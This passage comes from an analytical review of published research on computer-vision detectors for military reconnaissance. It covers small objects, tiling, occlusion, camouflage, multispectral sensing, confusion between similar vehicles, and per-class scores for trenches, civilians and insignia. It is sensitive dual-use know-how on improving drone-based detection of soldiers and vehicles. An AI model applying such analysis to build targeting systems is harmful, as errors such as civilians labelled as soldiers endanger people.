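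Liu and Juang's absolute scores are oddly low. Becker and colleagues' small detector reached 33.7 per cent at 1,280 pixels on a stricter measure, compared with 15.9 per cent for Liu and Juang. Something other than object size probably lowered their scores, so the relative gains may not carry over to a better-trained detector.

### Cutting the image into tiles

Tiling keeps the camera's full resolution without needing a network that can take the whole image at once, but it can be slow. With tiles of 640 × 640 pixels and a 20 per cent overlap, a drone image of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels needs 32 tiles, so the detector runs 32 times instead of once.

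On VisDrone, raising the resolution worked better, as the earlier table shows. Becker and colleagues got a different result on DOTA, a collection of aerial images that are often several thousand pixels wide. They couldn't train a detector on whole images above 2,048 pixels because their graphics card ran out of memory. Adding tiles at full resolution raised the small YOLOv10's mAP@0.5 from 65.5 to 68.5 per cent, and a better way of merging the results raised it to 71.0. Processing time rose from 28 to 134 milliseconds per image. Wide-area satellite images of a battlefield would often be too large to process whole, too.

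The merging step matters because a tile's edge can cut an object in two. Ordinary software merges finished boxes, and a box around half a tank may overlap the full box too little for the software to remove it. Becker and colleagues instead combined the network's raw predictions before turning them into boxes, and gave less weight to predictions near a tile's edge. Their first version wrongly merged neighbouring objects, and on VisDrone it lost 20 to 25 points of recall on objects that overlapped another of the same class. That would be a serious fault when detecting soldiers moving in a group. A finer setting recovered most of the loss.

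False alarms are the other cost. Lenhard and colleagues applied tiling to their drone photographs, with these results at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| | Without tiles | With tiles |
|---|---|---|
| AP, smallest drones | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Smallest drones missed | 73.5% | 43.4% |
| AP, large drones | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Large drones missed | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Share of detections that were false | 23.5% | 42.6% |
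| AP, all drones | 53.0% | 58.0% |

Tiling the images gave the smallest drones more pixels and raised their AP by 17.9 points, whereas adding synthetic training images with rain, snow and fog had raised it by only 0.8. But large drones became harder to detect because they extended beyond the edges of the tiles, and the share of false detections nearly doubled. Overall AP still rose by five points.

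Tiling can be too slow to use on board a drone. In Ahmed and Pizarro's test on images of swimmers, boats and buoys, tiling raised mAP@0.5 on small objects from 34 to 42 per cent but cut the speed from 7.0 to 0.6 frames per second. Their proposed compromise uses the drone's altitude. When the drone is low and people look large, the software shrinks the image before tiling it, leaving fewer tiles to process. The more accurate of their two versions ran at 1.9 frames per second and scored 47 per cent on small objects.

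That 47 per cent can't fairly be compared with the lower figure for ordinary tiling, because shrinking the images moved many medium-sized objects into the "small" category, and those were presumably easier to detect than the objects already there. Over all sizes, ordinary tiling scored 62 per cent and the compromise 52. The altitude method is therefore about three times as fast but scores ten points lower.

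### Using several video frames

A distant soldier may be a few grey pixels in one frame and still stand out in a video because the pixels move. *Toward Versatile Small Object Detection with Temporal-YOLOv8* (van Leeuwen, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) uses this motion by filling the red, green and blue channels of an input image with three grey frames from different moments. An unmodified YOLOv8 can then compare the frames without extra computation.

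On TNO's own videos of people, ships, vehicles and animals, mAP rose from 58.3 per cent with one frame to 83.9 per cent with three. Using three frames loses colour and adds a short delay, because one of them comes from about half a second after the moment of interest.

Those scores are not comparable with STORE's, because the detector didn't have to name a class and the researchers accepted any box with an IoU of at least 0.01. They argue that for objects this small, the useful question is whether the detector directs the operator's attention to the right place. All the videos came from stationary cameras, and the method did slightly worse than single-frame detection on objects that stood still. It was also unreliable for people near moving vegetation. A soldier lying still in a hedge is therefore close to the worst case, and motion does not help in finding a trench.

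The approach can work even when the camera moves. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos*, Quan, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) gave detectors stacks of full-colour frames showing buoys filmed from a moving boat. Using three frames instead of one raised mAP@0.5 by 12.8 points for a very small YOLOv7 detector and by 8.1 points for a larger one. The size of the gain is uncertain because the dataset has only 509 labelled boxes, and only about a fifth of those would have been in the test set.

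On a much larger set of crowds filmed by fixed cameras, the small detector improved from 79.7 to 87.3 per cent. The larger detector started at 88.2 and did not improve at that threshold. The method therefore looks most useful on hardware that can't run a large detector. The small version still processed 55 frames per second on a computer designed for robots.

### Replacing IoU with a distance

The remaining remedies leave the image alone and change how the training program compares boxes. Wang and colleagues replaced IoU with a measure based on the distance between boxes. They treat each box as a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the object and calculate

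W² = (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + ((w₁ − w₂)/2)² + ((h₁ − h₂)/2)²

NWD = exp(−W/C)

where x and y give a box's centre, w and h its width and height, and C is a constant that they set to the average object size in the dataset. NWD stands for normalised Wasserstein distance, although it is a similarity score: identical boxes get 1, and the score falls smoothly as they move apart, even after they stop overlapping. With C at 12.8, a shift of 3 pixels each way gives 0.72 for a 10 × 10 box and for a 100 × 100 box alike.

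On AI-TOD, using NWD to choose the training examples raised a standard detector's AP from 11.1 to 16.1 per cent. Using it only to remove duplicate boxes raised AP to 11.9 per cent. The difference suggests that the shortage of positive examples was the main cause of the low AP. A related method, Dot Distance, compares only the centres of the boxes, and *CEM-FBGTinyDet* (2025) reports that it reduced missed objects on VisDrone by 22 per cent.

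Van Leeuwen and colleagues kept an IoU-based loss but enlarged small training boxes to at least 15 pixels in both width and height, which reduces the penalty for small errors. Without this step, their mAP fell from 83.9 to 67.3 per cent.

None of these training changes slows the detector down in use. They may reduce accuracy on larger objects, because NWD treats a 3-pixel error the same on a tank as on a patch, although it matters much less on the tank. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, warns that applying NWD to objects of every size can make the detector locate large ones less precisely. *CoSWA-YOLOv12* (2026), which detects malaria parasites in microscope images, avoids this by blending NWD with an IoU-based score, using mostly NWD for small objects and only the IoU-based score for large ones. This seems safer for a military detector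 that has to find both tanks and people.

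## Occlusion, camouflage and classes that look alike

An object can cover thousands of pixels and still be hard to detect. A bush may hide half of it, its paint may match the ground behind it, or it may look nearly identical to an object of another class. A better camera may help to tell two similar turrets apart, but it will not reveal a turret behind a bush.

### Partly hidden objects

Occlusion hides parts of an object, and does the most harm when those parts distinguish its class. If a bush hides a tank's turret, a detector may miss the tank, call it some other tracked vehicle, or draw a box around only the visible part. That box can also count as a miss, because if the annotators drew theirs around the whole tank, a box that exactly fits the visible 40 per cent has an IoU of only 0.4.

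*Baseline Assessment of Object Detection Models on Partially Occluded Objects* (Jefferson, 2022), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, measured the effect of occlusion on three detectors that are now dated. The test images came from PASCAL VOC 2010, whose annotators marked each object as occluded or not. YOLOv5 had the highest mAP, at 78.9 per cent, followed by Faster R-CNN at 68.6 per cent and a model that also detects object parts, such as wheels, at 55.1 per cent.

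Faster R-CNN's AP for aeroplanes was 84.5 per cent when they were in full view and 29.2 per cent when they were partly hidden. Averaged over all twenty classes, AP was 68.4 per cent for objects in full view and 46.7 per cent for partly hidden ones.

The loss varied greatly by class. The next table leaves out objects that annotators marked "difficult", as VOC's normal scoring does, so its aeroplane figures are higher than those above.

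| AP, per cent | Faster R-CNN: all | In full view | Occluded | YOLOv5: all | In full view | Occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 82.3 | 88.2 | 36.9 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 5.5 |
| Boat | 56.9 | 69.8 | 12.6 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 6.8 |
| Bicycle | 56.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 | 86.6 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| Horse | 83.3 | 82.3 | 78.3 | 85.7 | 55.1 | 39.9 |
| Person | 87.5 | 88.9 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 51.2 | 39.3 |
| Dining table | 51.6 | 40.9 | 49.9 | 57.8 | 24.8 | 37.6 |

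With Faster R-CNN, occlusion lowered the score for boats by 57 points but for horses by only four. Jefferson suggests that some classes have parts that are easy to recognise on their own. The detector scored higher on dining tables when they were occluded, probably because it learned from photographs that mostly show tables behind chairs and under plates.

YOLOv5 looks far worse than Faster R-CNN on occluded objects, and Jefferson ranks it last of the three. The scoring rule may explain much of that. When scoring one category, such as occluded aeroplanes, the program did not count boxes on other aeroplanes as true positives. It could then either ignore those boxes or treat them as false positives. Suppose a test has 100 aeroplanes, ten of them occluded, and a detector finds all 100 with no false alarms. If the program ignores boxes on the other 90, AP for occluded aeroplanes is 100 per cent.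 If it counts them as false positives, precision stays at about 10 per cent throughout the ranked list of detections, so AP is also about 10 per cent.

The YOLOv5 figures look like the second case. YOLOv5 scored 86.6 per cent on all bicycles, but only 55.0 on those in full view and 40.0 on the rest. Dividing the bicycles into two groups cannot make the detector that much worse at both. In every row of the table, its two partial scores add up to within ten points of its overall score, as would be expected if each group's boxes counted as errors in the other. Faster R-CNN's scores do not follow this pattern (88.9 and 81.4 for people), so its scoring program probably ignored the other group. If so, YOLOv5's 5.5 per cent for aeroplanes mostly reflects how few of them were occluded, and the study can't show which detector handles occlusion better.

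Faster R-CNN's drop on aeroplanes is more believable but may still be too large, because false alarms on empty background lower precision more for the smaller group, as they do for a rare class. The report gives no counts of occluded objects, so nobody can correct for this. The same problem weakens Jefferson's conclusion that all three detectors do badly in poor light, which is based on near-zero AP for most classes of "difficult" objects. VOC's annotators also marked well-lit objects as "difficult" if they were hard to identify.

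### Occluded military vehicles

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO (2025) tested how occlusion affects the recognition of military vehicles by CLIP, a family of models that match an image to the closest of several text descriptions. CLIP identifies the vehicle type but does not draw a box around the vehicle, so the test measures recognition alone. The 18 types included three similar tanks, the T-62, T-72 and T-90, and each type had about 30 test photographs.

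The researchers covered between 0 and 100 per cent of each photograph with grey, in steps of 5, using five patterns. For each pattern they calculated a robustness score, which is roughly the mean accuracy across all levels of cover divided by the accuracy on clear photographs. One of the stronger models was 81.0 per cent accurate on clear photographs. Its robustness score was 81.1 per cent for six vertical bars and 78.8 for a single edge sliding across the image, but only 62.2 for thin streaks of rain and 60.4 for dots of snow.

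At about 80 per cent coverage, the bars lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, to roughly 59 per cent, while rain hiding the same number of pixels lowered it by 60.2 points, to roughly 21 per cent. The gaps between bars still show whole wheels or a section of turret, whereas rain interrupts every part of the vehicle. For another model, maps of the pixels that influenced its answer showed that influence shifted partly to the background when rain covered only 20 per cent of the image.

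Robustness also depended on the type of network. A convolutional network, which builds its features up from small neighbourhoods, and a transformer, which compares distant parts of the image from the start, were equally accurate on clear photographs (34.8 per cent). Under snow, the transformer's robustness score was 60.0 per cent, while the convolutional network's was 38.2 per cent.

Training on 16 photographs per type raised accuracy but lowered the robustness score, so the score is easy to misread. Multiplying the score by the clear accuracy gives the mean accuracy in the last column.

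| Training on military vehicles | Accuracy, clear | Robustness score, snow | Mean accuracy over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| All layers | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

The fully trained model had a lower robustness score than the untrained one, but it was at least as accurate at every level of snow. When snow covered 30 per cent of the image, the model with only its final layer trained was 43.1 per cent accurate, compared with 49.1 per cent for the untrained model.

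Flat grey shapes are a crude substitute for smoke and branches, and they covered the background as well as the vehicle. Van Woerden and colleagues also give no scores for individual types. With about the same number of images for each of the 18 types, a classifier could reach 93.3 per cent accuracy while misclassifying every image of one type.

### Camouflage

Camouflage makes an object's colours similar to the background's, which weakens the edges a detector's early layers rely on along the object's outline. Camouflage patches also create strong edges inside the outline, where the object has no real boundary. The deeper layers then receive fragments that don't combine into the shape of a tank or a person. The detector will probably give the object a low confidence or no box at all, and even if it finds the object, it may get the class wrong.

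Natural backgrounds can have the same effect on objects without camouflage paint. *Performance optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for robust drone detection in visually complex environments* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) reports tests on small drones filmed in front of trees, where rotor arms look like branches. On the harder of two test sets, YOLOv5 missed 44.0 per cent of the drones. Adding features from FEDER, a model designed to find camouflaged animals, reduced this to 13.9 per cent, and the share of false boxes fell from 3.8 to 1.1 per cent. On the other test set, the share of missed drones barely changed, from 19.9 to 20.5 per cent, and the share of false boxes rose from 7.3 to 16.6 per cent.

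Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement on military vehicles in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, another TNO study. They trained a detector on 24 photographs of each of 15 vehicle types, none camouflaged, then tested it on seven of those types with and without camouflage. The mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 86.6 per cent without camouflage and 56.8 per cent with it. The two test sets show different vehicles in different places, so camouflage may not account for the whole difference.

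Camouflage also hides parts of a vehicle, and one of their experiments helps separate the effect of this occlusion from that of the camouflage pattern. Adding training images with plain black bars across them, which expose a detector to hidden parts but not to camouflage, raised mAP on the camouflaged vehicles to 62.6 per cent. Adding images with realistic generated camouflage raised it to 69.9 per cent. Occlusion therefore seems to explain part of the loss but not most of it.

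### Per-class results on MHCD2022

*Extraordinary MHNet* (Liu and Di, 2023) introduced MHCD2022, a dataset of 3,000 images of camouflaged military objects in five categories. Liu and Di found that earlier methods performed poorly on it and that their own network, MHNet, did significantly better.

Truong, Tran and Phan (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Synthetic Data Refinement for Lightweight Military Camouflaged Object Detection*, give AP for every class, using the smallest versions of six YOLO detectors. People make up 76 per cent of the labelled objects in the training set, which has only 145 military vehicles and 129 warships. (The stated split adds up to 3,480 images, so the 480 validation images probably come from the 2,400 training images. The 600 test images appear to be separate.)

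The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are for YOLO26 after the researchers added restyled photographs and either half or a quarter of their 3D renderings, chosen for their likeness to real images.

| AP, per cent | Six detectors, original data | YOLO26, original data | YOLO26, half the renderings | YOLO26, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 81.2–86.4 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
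| Tank | 66.1–79.8 | 70.3 | 79.2 | 72.5 |
| Warship | 58.2–79.8 | 79.8 | 76.2 | 66.9 |
| Aeroplane | 44.1–65.7 | 65.7 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| Military vehicle | 20.1–42.3 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 35.2 |
| Mean (mAP) | 54.0–68.0 | 68.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 |

All six detectors did best on camouflaged people, which contradicts any general claim that detectors fail on camouflaged soldiers. But camouflaged people were also by far the most common class, and the detectors only had to label them "person", not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

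The training set had slightly fewer warships than military vehicles, yet every detector scored at least 24 points higher on warships, so scarcity doesn't explain why military vehicles were the weakest class. A warship usually has a distinctive outline and open water around it. "Military vehicle" is a broad class whose members can look like tanks, so confusion with tanks may be part of the reason, but AP alone isn't enough to confirm this.

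With half the renderings added, YOLO26's mAP rose by 5.7 points, and aeroplanes contributed 4.3 of those points. With a quarter of the renderings, mAP still rose by 1.4 points, even though AP fell by 4.3 points for military vehicles and by 12.9 for warships.

MHCD2022 has no matching set of uncamouflaged objects, so these scores can't be used to measure how much of the difficulty comes from camouflage. They do show that detectors can score well above zero on camouflaged objects. *Detection of camouflage targets based on attention mechanism and multi-detection layer structure* reports 76.6 per cent mAP and 8.5 per cent of targets missed on a different camouflage dataset of 4,300 images.

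### What infrared and multispectral images add

An ordinary camera records reflected red, green and blue light. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces radiate, so a warm object can stand out even when its colours match the background. A multispectral camera records more, narrower bands of light, so two greens that look identical to the eye may differ in one of them.

Peng, Lai and colleagues (2024) report in *Camouflaged target detection based on multimodal image input pixel-level fusion* that colour images of camouflaged targets are rich in texture but show the targets' position poorly, while infrared images show position clearly but have little texture. They fed both into one detector by adding the infrared image as a fourth channel, which required only about 10,000 extra parameters. Their detector of camouflaged people reached 96.5 per cent accuracy, but they also changed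 its loss function and anchor boxes, so that result isn't due to infrared alone.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *MCOD* by training the same models on colour and on eight-band images. Their dataset has 1,527 images of camouflaged objects in parks, gardens and streets. The models mark an object's pixels instead of drawing a box. The table shows results for C2FNet-V2, one of the better models in the test, scored from 0 to 1 on how well the marked shape matches the true one.

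| Objects | Colour | Eight bands |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.743 | 0.810 |
| Small | 0.647 | 0.734 |
| Partly hidden | 0.749 | 0.813 |
| Overexposed | 0.634 | 0.685 |

The extra bands helped most with small objects. A second model also improved overall, from 0.632 to 0.677, but got slightly worse in uneven light.

In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (November 2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues photographed camouflaged scale models of five kinds of military vehicle from a drone with three cameras. One camera measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on the surface that reflected them.

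| Input | mAP@0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 73.1% | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| Multispectral | 75.7% | 92.3% | 58.6% |
| Polarisation | 77.2% | 91.7% | 61.6% |
| All three stacked into one image | 78.3% | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| Three detectors, results combined | 82.7% | 89.9% | 70.4% |

In the last row, a separate detector runs on each image. The system accepts a vehicle if at least two detectors agree on it, or if any one has a confidence above 0.75. Compared with polarisation alone, this raised recall by about nine points and lowered precision by about two, so the cameras seem to miss different vehicles. In one example, the infrared detector missed a metal tank, which Wang and colleagues attribute to bare metal giving off little heat radiation.

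The size of the gain is uncertain because the study elsewhere reports 73.8 per cent for the polarisation detector, which would make the gain 8.9 points instead of 5.5. The drone also carried a colour camera, but it was used only for reference, so the results don't show how much the three special cameras would improve on an ordinary one. The study doesn't report AP for individual classes.

Infrared adds little when a colour detector already works well. For cars, people and trucks seen from the ground, *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods on ground-based and air-based platforms* (2022) lists AP of 96.5, 97.0 and 98.5 per cent in colour, and 97.3, 97.5 and 99.6 per cent in infrared. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), greyscale and night-vision images gave higher mAP than thermal ones. That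 study trained and tested on a different dataset for each type of image, so the ranking may reflect the datasets as much as the cameras.

### Classes that look alike

Two vehicle types can look alike even in full view and without camouflage, differing only in the shape of a turret or the number of road wheels. If a detector can't tell the M109 howitzer from the Panzerhaubitze 2000 and was trained on equal numbers of each, it will tend to score both classes at about 0.5. Its choice between the two labels is then effectively random, even though it has clearly found a howitzer.

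With five indistinguishable types, each would get a score of about 0.2. This is below the default threshold of 0.25, so the operator would see no box. Resemblance between classes can therefore cause a missed detection as well as a wrong label.

Confusing two similar types of howitzer also lowers AP more than one might expect. Suppose a test has 100 of each type, and the detector draws a perfect box around all 200 but guesses the labels. Each type gets about 100 boxes, and half of them are right. Recall and precision are both 50 per cent, and AP is about 25 per cent.

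A confusion matrix distinguishes this kind of failure from a failure to find the vehicles. The program matches boxes to objects by overlap alone, ignoring the labels, and then counts which label each object received. Here is an invented example at one confidence threshold:

| True class | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "howitzer" | Labelled "scout car" | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (100) | 88 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
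| Howitzer (100) | 52 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Scout car (100) | 1 | 1 | 90 | 8 |
| Background | 4 | 1 | 3 | – |

Recall for howitzers is only 40 per cent, mainly because the detector mislabels them rather than missing them. The howitzer row shows that it found 92 out of 100 but labelled 52 of them as tanks. These errors also lower precision for tanks, which is 61 per cent (88 of the 145 boxes labelled "tank" are right). The matrix applies to only one confidence threshold. If the 52 wrong labels all had confidences below 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.5 would move them into the "missed" column, and the same weakness would look like a failure to find howitzers.

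Confusion of this kind probably explains much of the drop that Stein and colleagues measured. Six of their seven camouflaged types have a turret, a barrel and tracks, and most of the photographs are close-ups in which the vehicle is clearly visible. The researchers conclude that the difficulty was recognising the type, not finding the vehicle. They publish neither a confusion matrix nor AP for each type, so their conclusion is an inference from the photographs. Scoring the same boxes while ignoring the labels, as the satellite study of ships did, would test it.

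Models can tell similar types apart, at least in clear photographs. The fully trained CLIP model named 93.3 per cent of vehicles correctly across 18 types, including three Soviet-designed tanks. Occlusion makes the task harder by hiding the few details that differ. It may also bias errors towards particular classes. Tousi (2025), in *Evaluating Model to Human Alignment Image Occlusion*, found from confusion matrices that models trained only on images favoured particular categories whatever the hidden object was, while models trained on images and text made mistakes more like those of people. If a detector favours the class "tank", occlusion could leave recall for tanks largely unchanged while sharply reducing it for every similar vehicle.

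### When annotators disagree

A score measures only agreement with the ground-truth labels, which may be wrong for objects that look alike or are half hidden. The studies of military vehicles above don't report how often two annotators gave the same label, but the effect of disagreement on a score can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a vehicle is one of two types, equally common, and two annotators working independently agree on 80 per cent of them. If each is right with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

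q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

This gives q = 0.89. A detector that always named the true type would match one annotator's labels 89 per cent of the time. Its recall and precision would both be 89 per cent, and its AP would be only about 79 per cent (0.89 × 0.89).

Label errors limit the AP a detector can reach, but they can't explain very low scores. YOLO26 reached an AP of 39.5 per cent on military vehicles in MHCD2022. For label errors alone to account for that score, the two annotators would have to agree on only about 53 per cent of vehicles, barely more than if they had tossed coins.

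The ceiling isn't strict either. If the same annotator labelled the training and test images and always called a certain kind of ditch a trench, a detector could learn that habit and score higher than one that correctly told the two apart. Annotators who share a habit also agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

People also differ on where to draw the box, which is why Lenhard and colleagues also report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.25. For their combined detector, lowering the threshold from 0.5 raised mAP from 77.4 to 94.6 per cent on the harder set of drone images, but only from 83.2 to 84.8 on the other. On the harder set, many of the detector's boxes were evidently in the right place but didn't overlap the annotators' boxes enough to count at 0.5. Some of that mismatch is probably the detector's own error, which can't be separated from variation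 among annotators without a second set of hand-drawn boxes.

Giving annotators better information than the detector gets can reduce guessing. Li and colleagues let their annotators consult all eight bands and spent more than 1,800 hours on labelling and review. This probably made the labels more accurate, but some labelled objects may be practically invisible in the colour images. Part of the performance gap between colour and eight-band images in their test may therefore come from objects that no colour detector could have found.

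## Published results for trenches, insignia and civilians

Few published tests report separate scores for trenches, insignia or civilians. Those that do report none close to zero, even though one would expect very low scores for classes that are scarce, small and similar to others.

### Trenches and civilians in the Military Assets Dataset

The most direct evidence comes from the Military Assets Dataset, a public collection of 26,315 images on Kaggle. It has 12 classes, including trenches, civilians and civilian vehicles. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, trained the large version of YOLOv8 on it and published the AP of every class. (Their main interest was SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a detection, so that an operator can check whether the detector reacted to a turret or to a shadow.)

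| Class | AP@0.5 | AP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| Artillery | 94.8% | 73.7% |
| Soldier | 94.3% | 72.0% |
| Camouflaged soldier | 93.5% | 71.8% |
| Military vehicle | 92.4% | 69.9% |
| Military aircraft | 92.0% | 68.2% |
| Military truck | 91.8% | 70.5% |
| Warship | 91.4% | 67.3% |
| Weapon | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| Civilian vehicle | 89.6% | 64.5% |
| Civilian | 87.2% | 63.1% |
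| Trench | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Mean of the twelve | 91.6% | 68.6% |

Trenches, civilians and civilian vehicles are the three weakest classes on both measures, as is usually expected, but the gap is much smaller than expected. Trenches are only 8.2 points behind tanks at the looser threshold, and camouflaged soldiers scored higher than aircraft.

AP can't be much higher than the share of objects a detector finds, so this detector must have correctly boxed roughly 87 per cent or more of the test trenches at some confidence threshold. Recall could be lower at the threshold an operator uses. Al-Omari and colleagues report recall only for all classes together (88.3 per cent, with a precision of 90.7 per cent).

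The mean would have hidden a failure on one class fairly well. If trench AP had been zero, the mean across the twelve classes would have been 84.4 per cent, still above the 83.4 per cent the same study reports for Faster R-CNN with default settings. If AP had been zero for the three weakest classes, the mean would have been 69.6 per cent.

The paper's headline mAP is 92.3 per cent, but its class scores average 91.6. That gap is equivalent to 8.4 points on a single class. Leaving one class out of the mean doesn't explain it, because dropping even trenches, the lowest-scoring class, only raises the average to 92.0. The two figures may come from different training runs, or one of the class scores may be a misprint.

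The two figures, 91.6 and 92.3 per cent, fall on either side of 91.7 per cent, the highest mean possible with one of twelve classes at zero. Taken literally, the lower figure allows for a class at zero and the higher one does not. Even with a mean of 92.3, trench AP could have been as low as 7.6 per cent if every other class had been perfect.

### How demanding the test was

Al-Omari and colleagues state that they used 70 per cent of the images for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing, but their image counts (21,978, 2,941 and 1,396) give 83.5, 11.2 and 5.3 per cent. The test set is therefore about a third of the size the stated split would give. They may have used a division that came with the dataset, in which case their assurance that no scene appears in more than one part depends on whether whoever assembled it kept the scenes separate.

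The paper describes trenches as underrepresented and suggests generating more images of them. However, it shows the class counts only in a chart and doesn't give the number of trenches in the test set, so it is unclear how stable the trench score is.

The photographs may also be easier for a detector than the paper's description suggests. Al-Omari and colleagues describe drone and satellite views of Saudi deserts, coasts and cities. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a metre-long rifle would span two pixels, and no detector would reach 90.2 per cent on weapons that small. If "weapon" includes hand-held ones, many of the pictures must have been taken from much closer.

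The high scores for both "soldier" and "camouflaged soldier" are suspicious too. Most soldiers wear camouflage uniforms, so the two classes overlap in meaning. A detector that couldn't separate them would score far lower on both, so something in the pictures must distinguish them. The pictures of each class may have come from different collections, with different cameras, distances or backgrounds.

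The paper doesn't include a confusion matrix, so the AP of 87.2 per cent for civilians doesn't show how many of the errors are civilians labelled "soldier". The SHAP explanations might not reveal these errors either. The system produces an explanation only for a high-priority class (the examples given are weapons, artillery, tanks and aircraft), for a doubtful confidence such as 0.4 to 0.6, or when the operator asks. Under those settings, a civilian labelled "soldier" with a confidence of 0.9 would not trigger an explanation.

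For these reasons, 86.9 and 87.2 per cent are poor predictions of performance on new drone footage, though none of this makes a hidden near-zero score likely. No other team appears to have published per-class scores for this dataset, so the two figures can't be checked against other results.

In other military tests, the mean does hide a weak class, though not one that scores zero. In the camouflage test by Truong and colleagues, for example, military vehicles scored far below the mean. Liezenga and colleagues came closest to a near-zero military result, with scores of 10 per cent or less for small objects seen from the air, but those scores are for a size of object instead of a class.

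### Why boxes suit trenches badly

Trenches are hard to label with upright boxes. If a trench 300 metres long and 2 metres wide runs straight across the image, the box fits tightly. If it runs diagonally, the box has to be about 213 metres on each side, and the trench fills only 1.3 per cent of it. The detector then has to learn to recognise trenches from examples that are almost entirely grass.

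Removing duplicate boxes also becomes harder. If a second trench runs parallel to that one, 20 metres away, the two correct boxes have an IoU of 0.77, so non-maximum suppression may delete one as a copy of the other.

Branching also makes it unclear what counts as one trench. A main trench with four side trenches could be labelled as one object or five. If the annotators drew one box around the whole system and the detector draws five smaller ones, none of the five may cover half of the large box. The scoring program then records five false positives and one miss, even though the operator sees the entire system marked on the screen. A trench AP of zero could therefore mean that the detector and the annotators divided the trenches differently. Inspecting the boxes can show whether this happened or the detector failed to find the trenches.

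Segmentation avoids much of this by marking the pixels that belong to the trench. The trench's direction no longer matters, and the grass between two branches doesn't count as trench. A program can also compare all the trench pixels in an image at once, so there is no need to decide where one trench ends and the next begins unless the model has to outline each trench as a separate object. Rotated boxes are a partial solution, since they fit a straight trench but not a zigzag.

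Small errors can sharply lower segmentation scores on thin shapes, however. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a 2-metre trench is 4 pixels wide. If the predicted outline is shifted one pixel sideways, the prediction and the trench overlap on 3 of the 5 pixels they cover together across the width, for an IoU of 0.6. A two-pixel shift gives 0.33. In a drone image with 2-centimetre pixels, the trench is 100 pixels wide and a two-pixel shift barely lowers the IoU.

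### Trench detection in Ukraine

In *Vehicles and Fortifications Localization on the Image Based on Artificial Intelligence Aproaches* (2024), Basystiuk, Rybchak and Buravenko of Lviv Polytechnic trained a medium-sized YOLOv8 segmentation model on three classes (tanks, rocket launchers and trenches). Their main aim was to find the shape and position of fortifications in drone images. They took most of their pictures from open sources and acknowledge that they had too few and that the quality was uneven.

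The Lviv study reports an accuracy of more than 70 per cent on good-quality images with minor defects, but it is unclear what this measures. It could be precision, mAP or the share of trenches found. The study prints a confusion matrix without discussing it, and the restriction to good images leaves out much of what a reconnaissance drone records. Al-Omari and colleagues' figure of 86.9 per cent is newer and better defined, but it applies to bounding boxes on a different set of images, so it can't show whether trench detection has improved since the Lviv study.

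Trenches are also changing, which could make either model outdated. In *Russian field fortifications in Ukraine*, Africk has tracked the defences since the full-scale invasion and noted in November 2023 that many ran along tree lines. By February 2024, Russian forces had reinforced many existing trench systems with wood, concrete or metal. Africk also recorded new anti-vehicle ditches near villages in Bryansk oblast. A detector could easily mistake these ditches for trenches.

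ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, recommends responding to drones by replacing large strongpoints with scattered positions for three to eight people, hidden in natural cover such as tree lines, with overhead protection and decoys. These positions have no long dark line for a detector to find. If armies follow the advice, a model trained on open trenches from 2022 or 2023 could keep its score on old test images while missing most of the new positions. Annotators working from aerial images may also label the decoys as real.

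### Badges on paper and patches on sleeves

Published results on insignia can look excellent because the insignia are large and flat. In *Military Badge Detection and Classification Algorithm for Automatic Processing of Documents*, Gunasekara, Matharu and Joseph wanted to sort Canadian military documents by the badges printed on them. They couldn't use real documents because these contain sensitive information, so they used a program to paste up to ten badges onto blank forms and templates, tilt or flip them, and add blur and noise to imitate a scanner. The program recorded where it put each badge, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand.

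A YOLOv5 detector trained on these pages reached 99.5 per cent precision and 99.78 per cent recall. The same program generated the test pages, apparently from the same badge pictures, so the scores don't measure how well the detector handles creased original documents. The paper also gives no scores for individual badges. Still, the task is probably close to solved, since each printed badge has a fixed design and the page is mostly white.

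Hardly any of this applies to a patch on a soldier's sleeve. The pasted badges were 60 to 125 pixels wide on a 640 × 640 page. For an 8-centimetre patch to be 60 pixels wide in an image of that size, the image could span only 85 centimetres. A drone camera with a 65-degree field of view would have to be about 70 centimetres from the soldier. Using the full 3,840-pixel width of the drone image described earlier would increase that distance to 4 metres. Folds in the sleeve can also distort the patch.

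*Military Decision-Making Process Enhanced by Image Detection* (Žigulić, Glučina and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for military equipment, as the published correspondence with its reviewers makes clear. The abstract refers to "public military insignia videos and photos", but "insignia" seems to be a poor choice of word, and the reported 97.9 per cent mAP@0.5 is not a score for detecting insignia. The best and worst versions of the detector differ by 19 points on that measure, mainly because of the training method. The correspondence gives only overall scores.

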